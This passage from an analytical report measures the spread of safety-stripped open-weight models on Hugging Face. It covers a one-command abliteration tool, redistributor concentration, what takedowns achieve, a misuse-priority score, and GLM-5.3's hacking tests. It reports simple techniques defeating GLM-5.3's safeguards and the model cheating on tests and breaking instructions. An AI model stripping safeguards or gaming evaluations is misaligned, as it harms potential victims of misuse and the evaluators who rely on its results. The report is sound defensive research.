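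That explanation fits the study's other observation, that new stripped models came in waves after major base-model releases. But the study matched waves to releases by eye, and its account of the first wave puts the release of Alibaba's Qwen2 in mid-2023, a year too early. A better test would compare the number of new stripped models in the weeks before and after each release.

NPR's figures are totals, so they would keep rising even if the number of new models each month stayed the same. The tenfold rise by May 2026 means the total doubled about every 7 months if the figure of 600 refers to the middle of 2024, or every 5 months if it refers to the end. The rise from NPR's 6,000 to Stokel-Walker's 6,500 can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the two counts cover different tags.

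### The effect of the automated tool

In late 2025 a developer released a free tool that reduced abliteration to a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, when they made up 55.5% of all new originals. In the first quarter of 2026 the tool accounted for 54%. Average output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. Any forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed the jump.

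If the tool's 132 models were 55.5% of November's output, the total was about 238, and other methods produced about 106. That is more than the earlier monthly average of 89, so the tool added to the existing supply instead of replacing it. Over the whole period after the tool's release, the averages work out to roughly 185 models a month from the tool and roughly 155 from other methods. The tool therefore directly accounts for about three quarters of the increase over the earlier average.

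Part of the remaining quarter may also be due to the tool. In 10a Labs' full set of originals, 21% have no information about how their makers removed the safeguards, and another 17% can be identified as abliterated but not linked to a particular tool. But some people who used the tool would surely have removed the safeguards another way if it hadn't existed.

The comparison with 89 a month probably exaggerates the jump, because that figure is an average over 22 months in which output was most likely growing. If output had risen steadily from 40 originals in January 2024 to 138 in October 2025, the average would still be 89, but the trend would predict about 143 for November. The actual 238 would then be two thirds above the trend, compared with 167% above the average. To separate the tool's effect from earlier growth, a team should fit a trend to the months before the release, extend it,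 and measure how far the later months exceed it. A jump this fast, with more than half of the new models made with one tool, would almost certainly remain after this adjustment, but it would be smaller than 3.8 times.

The tool also brought in new producers. Their cumulative number rose from about 640 to at least 1,055, but a cumulative count can only go up, so the monthly rate is more informative. About 29 new producers appeared each month before the tool's release, and about 92 a month afterward.

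People who used the tool also published more, averaging 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned models on data without refusals. Although the tool's users had less than five months to publish a second model, only about 49% of them published just one, compared with 69% to 75% for fine-tuning methods. One producer used the tool on models from 72 base families in 79 days. If producers like this one routinely work through new releases, the lag should shorten, though nobody has measured whether it has.

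The tool's creator told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had made more than 3,500 models with it. 10a Labs' percentages imply only about 800 originals by early March. The creator's figure covers more than two additional months and may include quantized copies.

### Stripped models' share of new uploads

Some of this growth would have happened even if interest in stripped models had stayed the same, because the whole hub was growing. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites earlier research that found exponential growth in the number of models on Hugging Face. The hub had about 700,000 models in June 2024, according to Lin and colleagues, and over 2 million in September 2025, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. These counts imply that the number of models doubled about every 10 months.

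Lin and colleagues' doubling time of 5.3 months is much shorter, which suggests the share of stripped models was rising. But the two periods overlap for only nine months, and if copies account for much of the growth in stripped models, the difference almost disappears.

The hub gained about 1.3 million models over those 15 months, or 87,000 a month. The 872 uncensored models from March 2025 would be roughly 1% of an average month's gain. That monthly figure includes image generators, speech systems and original models, and it leaves out models that people uploaded and later deleted. The share among new derivatives of language models must be higher, perhaps several times higher.

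Originals probably made up a larger share of the hub's uploads after the automated tool appeared. The number of originals uploaded each month nearly quadrupled within a few months, while the hub took until 2026 to grow from 2 million to 3 million models. The share would have stayed level only if the hub's total monthly uploads had also nearly quadrupled.

A lineage graph could replace these guesses with a direct measurement. For each month, a team would divide the number of new stripped fine-tunes and merges by the number of all new fine-tunes and merges of language models. Both counts should come from the same crawl and exclude quantized copies. None of the three teams that compiled lists of stripped models published these monthly ratios.

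### Which base models people modify

The mix of base models behind stripped derivatives has changed quickly. In the first quarter of 2024, 10a Labs traced 1% of new repositories to Chinese base models and nearly all of the rest to Western ones. By the second quarter of 2025, the Chinese share had reached 55%, and it has since varied between 43% and 51%. Over the whole period, the Chinese share was 38%, and Alibaba's Qwen family made up 80% of it. Meta's Llama family made up 52% of the Western share, so Qwen and Llama each account for roughly 30% of all repositories.

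*Uncensored AI in the Wild* shows the same shift by comparing stripped models from before and after 1 March 2025. Qwen's share rose from 16.6% to 32.1%, and the share of Google's Gemma family rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. The share of Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% to 1.4%.

10a Labs attributes the Chinese share to people modifying Qwen because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese. As evidence, it cites differences between large producers. The largest producer of stripped Chinese models takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two other prolific producers take 83% and 69% from Western ones. These differences rule out a uniform move to Chinese models, but they don't show that popularity explains the total. A few producers with a strong preference for Qwen could raise its share even if everyone else ignored it.

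Gemma's rise is better evidence for the popularity explanation. Gemma is American, and its share nearly tripled while Qwen's nearly doubled. The Chinese share also stopped rising after mid-2025, which would be odd if producers increasingly preferred Chinese models. Both facts fit the simpler explanation that people modify whichever good models have come out recently.

A proper test would compare the number of stripped models in each family with the number of ordinary fine-tunes. Suppose that in one quarter Qwen gains 4,000 ordinary fine-tunes and 40 stripped models, while Llama gains 2,000 and 20. Qwen accounts for two thirds of the stripped models, but both families have 10 for every 1,000 ordinary fine-tunes, so popularity explains the whole difference. If Qwen had 80 stripped models instead, its rate would be twice Llama's, and popularity alone could not explain the excess.

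Model size is one possible explanation. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a range that suits laptops and home graphics cards, so a family with many models of that size will attract more attention. The comparison should therefore match models by size and age.

Another possibility is that some people modify Chinese models mainly to remove refusals on political topics that the developers trained them to avoid. The second most liked model on Lin and colleagues' list is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that an American company retrained to answer questions the Chinese government considers sensitive. Such a model may still refuse to help with a crime, so it should not count as safety-stripped without a test.

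The decline of Phi is similarly ambiguous. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, perhaps because of its specialised training for reasoning. But Phi may also have become less popular for every purpose. Only a comparison with its ordinary fine-tunes could show which explanation is right.

These percentages also depend on what 10a Labs counts. Its quarterly shares include quantized copies, merges and datasets as well as originals. If redistributors copied each stripped Qwen model more often than each stripped Llama model, Qwen's share would rise even if no one stripped more Qwen models. The shares also leave out the 777 of 12,360 repositories whose base model 10a Labs could not identify.

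### How deletions and labels distort the trend

A snapshot omits deleted models, and older models have had more time to disappear, so it undercounts early months the most and makes growth look faster than it was. Suppose producers publish 100 stripped models every month, and 3% of the surviving models disappear each month. After two years, only 48 of the first month's models are left. A researcher relying on the snapshot would wrongly conclude that monthly production had doubled.

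Deletions can't explain most of the rise that Lin and colleagues found. If production had been constant, about 12% of the surviving models would have had to disappear every month to produce the increase from 42 to 872 over 23 months. But deletions could explain a good part of a slower trend, and they happen in bursts. For example, 936 of the copies in 10a Labs' data disappeared along with one redistributor's account.

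Deletions also lengthen the measured lag. Stokel-Walker reported that the model the hub took down in October 2026, which was advertised for offensive cyber use, was a stripped version of GLM-5.3. If the first stripped version of a model is removed, a later crawl will record the next surviving one as the first. A producer who deletes and re-uploads a model causes the same error, because the new repository has a later creation date.

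Labels cause a different problem because the terms and methods people use change. The word "abliterated" only came into use in 2024, so a count of abliterated models has to start near zero that year, however many stripped models already existed. Some of the tenfold increase that NPR reported must come from people switching from retraining to abliteration. NPR also cites research by a US counterterrorism consortium showing that abliterated models now outnumber those stripped by other methods. The count of abliterated models is good evidence that the technique spread, but weaker evidence of how fast the total number of stripped models grew.

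A popular label also makes models easier to find. If users of the automated tool nearly always mention it on the model's page, a keyword search will find most of their models but may miss many older ones with vague descriptions. Some of the jump after November 2025 could therefore come from better detection. The count could also be inflated if makers add the label, because it is popular, to models that still refuse most harmful requests. Nobody knows whether the error rate of 10a Labs' classifier changed over the period.

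A team could check for this by hand-labelling a random sample from each quarter, including some models the keyword search missed, and correcting each quarter's count separately.

Repeated crawls would prevent most errors caused by deletion. A weekly crawl of the hub can record when each model was first and last found, so a later deletion doesn't erase the model from the history. It would also show to within a week when a base model's weights became available, and daily crawls of the main developers' pages could narrow that to a day.

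## Counting copies and estimating what removals achieve

Deleting a safety-stripped model from the hub achieves little if other accounts have already copied it. If the producer of the invented Larch-Unbound took it down, anyone could still download Larch-Unbound-Q4, the quantized copy that a redistributor published two days later. 10a Labs concludes that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce supply. It also argues that a few redistributors publish so many of the copies that acting against them would have a much larger effect. Testing that argument requires counting each original's copies, identifying who publishes them, and tracking what happens when a large account disappears.

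### Telling producers from redistributors

10a Labs separated original stripped models from copies to distinguish producers from redistributors. It counted a repository as a copy if the repository mainly repackaged an existing stripped model in a format suited to ordinary hardware.

By early March 2026 there were 3,471 originals from at least 1,055 producers, and 8,164 copies from at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the producers, or about 250 accounts, also redistributed. Some of these may only have quantized their own models rather than repackaged other people's. A lineage graph can distinguish the two by showing whether a copy and its parent belong to the same account.

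A program can also use the graph to assign each copy to the right original. It follows the parent links upward from the copy until it reaches a model that is not itself a copy. In the Larch family, Larch-Unbound-Q4 leads to Larch-Unbound, and Larch-Mix-Q4 leads to the merge, Larch-Mix. The family's one original therefore has one copy.

10a Labs used a simpler method and divided the number of copies by the number of originals, which gives 8,164 / 3,471, or about 2.4 copies per original. For the Larch family, this method would give two copies per original, because it counts the copy of the merge but not the merge itself. 10a Labs found 547 merges and did not count them as originals. Including them lowers the average to 2.0.

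Lin and colleagues' list gives a higher ratio, with 8,647 compressed models and 2,951 others, or 2.9 to 1. But the list also includes popular models that never had safeguards, and these probably attract more copies than most stripped models do.

### The skew behind the average

A single producer accounts for much of the average. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of its 192 originals:

1,800 / 192 ≈ 9.4 copies per original

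Without that producer, the average for everyone else is:

(8,164 − 1,800) / (3,471 − 192) = 6,364 / 3,279 ≈ 1.9 copies per original

This producer made under 6% of the originals but attracted 22% of the copies. Some individual models are even further from the average, such as the stripped model that a commercial AI service commissioned, which has 73 copies, about 30 times the average. With a distribution this uneven, the typical original could well have one copy or none. 10a Labs does not report the median, which is needed to check this.

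The average also depends on the age of the originals. Production rose sharply after an automated removal tool appeared in late 2025. At the reported rate of 338 a month, about 1,500 of the 3,471 originals were less than five months old when the data ended, and some of these would have gained copies later. It would be fairer to count the copies each original gains in its first 90 days and to leave out originals younger than that.

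The number of copies can also be a poor guide to how well a model would survive a removal, because one redistributor may publish the same model in several formats, each in its own repository. If Larch-Unbound had five copies from one account, the hub could remove all five by closing that account. Two copies from unrelated accounts would be harder to remove. A study of persistence should therefore count the accounts that hold each model and report how many originals have no copy on another account.

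### How concentrated the accounts are

Production is spread fairly widely. 10a Labs found that 61% of producers had published only one stripped model, and that the 22 most prolific accounts had made 31% of the originals. Copying is much more concentrated: three accounts made 52% of the copies.

| Redistributor | Copies | Share of all copies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,905 | 36% |
| Second | 936 | 11% |
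| Third | 364 | 4% |
| Fourth | 218 | 3% |
| Fifth | 127 | 2% |
| All others, at least 1,006 accounts | 3,614 | 44% |

The three largest accounts may not be independent, because the third-largest describes itself as part of the largest one's team. Those two accounts published 40% of the copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* suggests that the largest account belongs to a single contributor, but 10a Labs notes that the account calls itself a team. This difference matters for removals because a team may be able to continue after one member leaves or loses an account.

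Downloads are also concentrated. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top five accounts received 60.6% of all tracked downloads, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%. Those twenty accounts held 54% of the repositories and averaged about 8,000 downloads per repository, compared with about 1,500 for the other accounts.

The study's abstract says the top 5% of accounts had over 60% of downloads, but this must be a mistake for the top five accounts. The study covered 1,303 accounts, so the top 5% would be 65 accounts, and the top twenty alone had 85.8% of downloads. 10a Labs repeats the mistake and also describes the figure as a share of models instead of downloads.

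These download figures can't be compared directly with the 52% of copies, because the leading accounts in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* include producers as well as redistributors. The study reports that quantized models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. It concludes that the copies serve mostly as infrastructure and that people prefer the full-precision versions. If that were true, removing redistributors would hardly affect users.

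However, the 10.1% is almost certainly too low. It amounts to about 4.4 million downloads of quantized copies, while the largest redistributor alone had more than 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total. Even if only half of those were of quantized copies, they would exceed the 4.4 million counted for the whole dataset. The likely cause is that Sokhansanj labelled a repository as full precision whenever its name and tags did not state a lower precision, which must have put many quantized copies in the wrong group.

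### Copies outside the hub

Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't affect copies on other sites. Lin and colleagues searched five other model platforms for the account and model names on their list. They found 3,826 of the 11,598 models (33%) on at least one platform.

| Platform | Models found |
|---|---|
| OpenCSG | 2,473 |
| ModelScope | 1,670 |
| Kaggle | 83 |
| John Snow Labs | 78 |
| WiseModel | 1 |

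The counts add up to 4,305, which is more than the number of models, because some models were on more than one platform. At most 479 models were on two or more platforms, so at least 3,347 were on only one. Two platforms, OpenCSG and ModelScope, account for 96% of the listings.

The model cards on these platforms named Hugging Face as the source. Lin and colleagues explain that smaller platforms often mirror the hub's models to make their catalogues more attractive. Much of the spread may therefore come from bulk copying rather than from anyone choosing stripped models in particular. The result for ModelScope, a Chinese platform, is still surprising, because *Uncensored AI in the Wild* says the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there.

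The 33% could be too low or too high. The search would miss a model that someone had renamed or uploaded under another account, so the true spread may be wider. But the list also includes well-known base models that never had safeguards, which platforms would mirror anyway, so the share for deliberately stripped models could be lower. The search also recorded only whether a model was present, so it doesn't show whether the mirrors keep their copies when the hub deletes the source. After Lin and colleagues reported their findings to the platforms, OpenCSG and WiseModel promised to improve their services. Repeating the search would show whether the listings have since declined.

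Some people now copy models to guard against deletion. On 1 December 2026 a post on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, described a members-only archive that shares open-weight models over BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another instead of from a central server. The archive rewards members for keeping models that few others hold. On 30 November it listed 33 items totalling about 936 gigabytes, and 23 of them were models with their refusals removed.

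The archive is tiny compared with the thousands of stripped models on the hub. All 30 hub repositories it had copied were still online on 1 December, so it had not yet preserved anything the hub had lost. But according to the post, the archived files matched the hub's versions exactly. If the hub deleted those models, members would still have identical copies that the hub could not remove.

### Removing the largest redistributors

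Suppose the hub closed the three largest redistributors' accounts and nobody replaced them. It would lose 4,205 copies, and 3,959 would remain:

3,959 / 3,471 ≈ 1.1 copies per original

The average number of copies per original would fall by half but stay above one. Closing three accounts would also remove far more repositories than acting against many producers would.

| Accounts closed | Stripped repositories removed | Share of the 12,182 models |
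|---|---|---|
| The producer with 192 originals | 192 | 2% |
| The 22 most prolific producers | About 1,080 originals | 9% |
| The largest redistributor | 2,905 | 24% |
| The three largest redistributors | 4,205 | 35% |

These numbers support 10a Labs' claim that copying is the narrowest point in the supply chain. They are a weaker measure of how much removals would restrict access, because every original would still be on the hub unless its producer had already deleted it. Users would lose a convenient version that runs on cheaper hardware, but they could quantize the original themselves. Lin and colleagues mention that the hub offers a quantization service.

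Closing these accounts would also remove many legitimate models. The third-largest redistributor has published more than 26,000 models, of which 364 are stripped copies, so closing its account would delete over 25,000 others. 10a Labs puts the stripped share of this account's output at 6%, but 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%. On either figure, removing the individual copies would make more sense than closing the account.

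The hub could achieve more by removing originals and copies together. A model would then disappear only if all its copies came from the three closed accounts. If those accounts made 52% of the copies of every kind of model, and each copy were independent of the others, a model with *k* copies would disappear with probability 0.52 to the power *k*. That is 52% for one copy, 27% for two, and 0.3% for nine. Copies are not actually independent, but removals should still mostly eliminate obscure models and leave popular ones available.

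The average of 1.1 also can't show how many models would be left without a copy. If ten originals have 12 copies left between them, the average is 1.2 whether one popular model has all 12 or the copies are spread so that every original has at least one. In the first case, nine originals have no copy. A team with the full lineage graph could remove the three accounts from it and count the originals that no longer have a copy, but no published study reports that number.

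### If other accounts take over

All of these estimates assume that nobody steps in. If other accounts replaced a share *r* of the 4,205 lost copies, the new average would be:

copies per original = (3,959 + *r* × 4,205) / 3,471

| Share replaced | Copies on the hub | Copies per original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,959 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 5,010 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 6,062 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 7,113 | 2.0 |
| All | 8,164 | 2.4 |

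There are good reasons to expect a high share. The largest redistributor works partly from users' requests and has about 3,000 public discussions in its request system. If its account closed, those users would still want quantized models and could ask someone else. Converting the models is not a serious obstacle either, since the third-largest account alone has converted more than three times as many models as there are stripped copies.

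Replacement would probably be uneven, though. New redistributors would have reason to start with recent and popular models, and might never return to old ones that nobody requests. The three accounts made about 160 stripped copies a month over the period 10a Labs studied. A successor working at that pace would immediately match their output of new copies but would need more than two years to replace the whole back catalogue. Removals could also discourage potential successors, especially if the hub kept closing their accounts.

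After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from the hub. 10a Labs does not say who removed them or why. Without that redistributor's 936 copies, the average falls only from 2.4 to 2.1.

10a Labs says that the 936 models persist as downstream copies. This is plausible, since the originals were separate repositories and many people had presumably downloaded the files. But 10a Labs did not count how many of the originals still had a copy on the hub, or how many gained a new one after the account disappeared. The case shows that a large redistributor can disappear without much effect on the average, but it gives no estimate of *r*.

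A researcher could take the originals that this account had copied and check how many received a new copy from another account in the three months after the removal. Some would have received one anyway, so the researcher should compare them with originals of similar age and popularity that the account had never copied. The difference between the two groups would estimate how much of the new copying was replacement.

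The second, older case comes from *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which describes an account that created many popular quantized versions of both ordinary and stripped models, and then became less active. Other accounts evidently met the demand, since 10a Labs later counted 8,164 copies and the earlier account is not among the five largest redistributors it lists.

This is reasonable evidence that one dominant redistributor can give way to another, but weaker evidence about takedowns, because the account slowed down without losing its existing models. It still ranked among the top twenty by all-time downloads, and its successors had no reason to fear that the hub would remove their work. Sokhansanj relies on Reddit discussions for the slowdown and gives no monthly counts, so we don't know how long the transition took or whether copying dipped during it.

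The evidence suggests that the 4,205 copies are unlikely to all disappear permanently. An average of 1.1 is best treated as the lowest plausible result for the hub, and the long-run average would probably be closer to 2. A temporary drop could still help if it delayed access to a newly released and unusually capable model.

### What the hub removes

Hugging Face bans models designed for cyberattacks, but it is unclear whether the ban covers a model that just doesn't refuse requests. The company appears to interpret the ban narrowly, since the stripped version of GLM-5.3 that it took down in October 2026 was advertised in its name as a tool for offensive cyber use.

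When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same account was still offering another abliterated version of GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions to access its files, and the uploader claimed the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The account also offered other models marketed as unrestricted, one of them updated within the previous few days. The two versions of GLM-5.3 may not have been identical, but anyone who wanted a stripped copy of that model could still get one from the same source.

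Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he saw offering the results to everyone without restriction as different. This distinction is the best argument for removals that leave some copies of a model available. Their value depends on how many people would give up once the easiest source was gone, which can't be inferred from the number of surviving copies.

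Lin and colleagues say that the hub's moderators may delete content after users report it, but that the hub doesn't proactively restrict uploads of uncensored models. They treat the 16.5% of models on their list with a "Not-For-All-Audiences" marker as flagged by the hub for breaking its policy. But the marker only warns visitors, and the models remain available, so that figure is little help in estimating how often the hub removes anything.

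Clear-cut malware gets a faster response. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the hub disabled five repositories that carried malicious code, including some advertised as "uncensored", although a copy of one remained on another registry.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the hub for about $12.9 billion, and the pending sale could change the policy. In the announcement, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would remain an open platform and continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder". He also said Nvidia could help improve safety, among other things, but did not mention stripped models or changes to the content policy.

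Nvidia could keep these promises whether it leaves the present rules alone or removes stripped derivatives while continuing to host the official models they came from. It sells many of the chips that people use to run downloaded models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the hub's catalogue large. As a much bigger company, it may also face more pressure over what the hub distributes. Until the deal closes, there is little basis for predicting which consideration will matter more.

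Anyone measuring copies over this period should record the date of each policy change and large removal. Otherwise, a fall in the number of copies on the hub could look like a loss of interest when people had merely moved them elsewhere.

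## Judging which derivatives matter for misuse

A count of safety-stripped models gives every repository the same weight, so a small model that can barely write a working script counts as much as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser. The count also doesn't show whether anybody runs either model, or why.

A census of stripped models can also omit models that matter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test of GLM-5.2, an official open-weight model from Z.ai. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. Nobody needs to strip such a model before misusing it, so the census would leave it out.

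### Four scores for each derivative

How much a derivative matters for misuse depends on how capable it is in a harmful domain, how readily it complies with harmful requests, how easy it is to run, and whether there is evidence that people use it.

Capability here means the share of hard tasks in the domain that a model completes when it doesn't refuse. Each domain needs its own score, because a model that writes convincing scam emails may be useless for hacking. The tests of harmful requests described earlier measure compliance. Ease of running depends mostly on size. A quantized model with 8 billion parameters fits on a laptop, while one with 700 billion takes about 350 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so it needs a server. Evidence of use includes applications built on the model, forum posts that recommend it, and criminal cases in which investigators identified it.

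A simple way to combine the four is to score each from 0 to 1 and multiply:

priority = capability × compliance × ease × use

Multiplying suits the first three scores because a model that scores zero on any of them is no help to an attacker. But the use score should never be zero, because people run these models privately and a model may be in use without any evidence of it. The example below gives 0.2 to a model with no evidence of use beyond downloads and 0.5 to one that appears in public applications with unclear purposes. Documented harmful use would score 1.

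### One capable model against 100 weak ones

Suppose a hub holds 100 small stripped models that run on any laptop and almost never complete a hard hacking task. It also holds one large stripped model that completes 12% of such tasks but needs rented hardware.

| | Capability | Compliance | Ease | Use | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each weak model | 0.001 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.00018 |
| All 100 weak models, added up | | | | | 0.018 |
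| The capable model | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.024 |

The capable model has a higher priority than the other 100 combined, although it makes up only 1% of the count. This ranking could easily change, because the scores for ease and use are judgements, while those for capability and compliance come from tests. If a second researcher considered rented hardware a bigger obstacle and scored ease at 0.25, the capable model's priority would fall to 0.012, below the weak models' total.

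Adding up the weak models' scores is also a judgement, and it probably gives them too much weight, because they probably all fail at the same tasks. An attacker who downloads all 100 would then gain little over one who downloads a single model. If the group counts as one model, the capable model scores 133 times as much, and it would still score higher if its ease and use scores were both a tenth as high.

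Anyone who publishes such a ranking should therefore show the four scores separately. Leaving use out of the product may be better still, because people tend to adopt models that are capable, compliant and easy to run, so multiplying by use counts those qualities twice.

### Where stripped models turn up

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for evidence that stripped models are being used. Among 44,705 candidate projects, it identified 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to a stripped model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing tools. The applications had about 11,600 stars (users' bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each, so most probably have few users.

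About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, compared with 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated removal tool caused a jump in uploads to the hub. 10a Labs concludes that applications follow ease of installation more closely than the supply of models. It points to a separate model registry that was maturing at the time and lets people install a model with one command. One family of stripped models powers 499 of the applications, mainly because that registry offers it by default.

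The timing alone is weak evidence, because AI coding assistants were also improving in 2025 and made every kind of application quicker to write. Comparing these applications with ones that use ordinary models would show how much of the growth was specific to stripped models. The applications' documentation is better evidence. It mentions the registry for 43% of the applications and direct downloads from Hugging Face for only 14%.

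Lin and colleagues also looked for commercial services, narrowing 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services to 188 likely cases. They could identify the underlying models for 65 of these, and 52 of the 65 used at least one model from the team's list. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered erotic role-play, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The number of services using listed models is probably higher, since the models behind the other 123 likely cases remain unknown.

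The team also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved models on its list. Twenty of them promoted applications. In the rest, experienced users mostly explained how to build a private alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale. The 32 listings are a small share of the 16,106 the team collected, but the search relied on models' names and would miss sellers who concealed which model a product used, as some services do. One role-play site had renamed two stripped models to hide their origin.

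The models in these applications are often not the most capable ones. One 13-billion-parameter model powered 18 of the 52 web services. One GitHub developer's hacking assistant and malware generator both ran on a safety-stripped derivative of Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023. This is partly because both studies ended before the strongest current open models came out. But erotic role-play also requires much less ability than hacking, so most of the web services may need only an old model that is cheap to run.

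Evidence from individual users is anecdotal. NPR reported that somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the automated removal tool to a user who wanted AI help with scam calls. These reports show that some people with harmful aims seek out stripped models, but not how many do or whether the models' answers helped them.

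### Why one team found 25% malicious and another 6%

10a Labs classified 411 of its 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues, who also searched GitHub, found 229 applications and classified 14 (6%) as built for malicious services. If the true share were 25%, a sample of 229 should contain about 57, so chance can't explain the gap.

Different definitions could explain much of it. 10a Labs classed an application as explicitly malicious if it was designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It labelled all the others "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless ones. Lin and colleagues counted applications as malicious if they were tailored to erotic role-play, erotic storytelling, hacking or malicious code, and described most of the rest as benign. All 14 of their malicious cases were for role-play or storytelling.

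Security tools are the hardest to classify, because a program that looks for weaknesses in a network can help the network's owner or an intruder. 10a Labs' data include 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. If all 266 were among the 411 malicious applications, 145 of the other 1,377 applications would be malicious, or about 11%. Classifying security tools strictly could therefore account for most of the difference between the two teams.

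The searches differed too. Lin and colleagues searched for model names, while 10a Labs also searched for 37 application-related keywords and 21 topic tags, which probably brought in more projects that describe themselves as hacking tools. Lin and colleagues' list also includes popular base models that have not been safety-stripped, and harmless projects built on those would lower the malicious share.

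Finally, Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read every candidate and flagged a case only when both agreed, which tends to lower the count. 10a Labs used a single pass by a language model, with no human check. The two teams could settle the matter by labelling the same few hundred applications under both definitions. Until they do, neither percentage is a good estimate of how much use is criminal, especially since a project with no users counts as much as one with thousands.

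### What download counts show

Download counts are the most widely available evidence of use, but they are poor evidence of misuse. An automated software test that runs 20 times a day and downloads the model each time could add 7,300 downloads in a year without anyone reading the model's output. Download counts can also understate use by just as much. Lin and colleagues found that the role-play site with the renamed models had over 14,000 active users, but its operators may have needed to download each model only once.

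In Sokhansanj's data, 9.7% of the models had no download figure. If a researcher treats the missing figures as zeros, the 43.1 million recorded downloads average about 5,000 per model. Excluding those models raises the average to about 5,500. The choice matters more for a ranking, where counting a missing figure as zero would put even a popular model at the bottom.

Hub figures also exclude downloads from other sites. Applications refer to the separate registry three times as often as to direct downloads from the hub, so the hub's count may leave out the main way developers get stripped models.

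The public figures also don't identify users, so even complete and accurate counts could measure only how much interest a model attracts. The counts are most useful for comparing similar models over the same period, and a tenfold difference is more reliable than a twofold one.

### What current open models can do

The most detailed recent evidence on capability is about hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. It compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026) sets out the main results in *Open weights, no brakes*.

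| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full takeover of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

On the first test, the success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. On the second, GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, and Anthropic concludes that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. GLM-5.3's four successes in 100 tasks are weak evidence on their own. But one researcher also had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

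Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous. Its report acknowledges that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

GLM-5.3 is further behind in Z.ai's own figures because they compare it with a newer closed model, Mythos 5. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). In a timed test of building attacks, Mythos 5 had finished 181 tasks after two hours and GLM-5.3 had finished 105. After six hours the totals were 247 and 130, so the extra four hours helped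 Mythos 5 much more.

Government testers had already found strong hacking ability in GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI agreed for narrow tasks, but rated GLM-5.2 as similar to the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. This difference matters for a capability score because a real intrusion usually takes many steps.

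Scores can also overstate the ability of a model that cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate tests by Irregular, a security company, GLM-5.3 succeeded in some multistage attacks but also broke instructions. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model reached its answer before they count it as a success.

Capability scores go out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai rewarded the model in training for finding flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. Its score for building attacks was more than double that of GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier. A stripped derivative of GLM-5.3 would probably keep most of this ability, since removing refusals by editing the weights directly barely affects the quality of answers. Vonk estimates that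 removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200, which would stop few serious attackers. By contrast, most models in the published lists of stripped models derive from much weaker parents.

### Image models and sexual abuse

The best-documented harm comes from image generators, which the main lists of stripped language models exclude. Bengio and colleagues state that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The evidence is stronger here than for hacking because the image is itself the harm, so investigators don't have to establish whether a model's advice contributed to a later crime.

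Sexual deepfakes of real people are also widespread. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people, most of them on a site that specialises in image models. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total, an average of about 430 each. Women were the targets of 96%, and many of the models' pages signalled that the models were meant for producing intimate images without consent.

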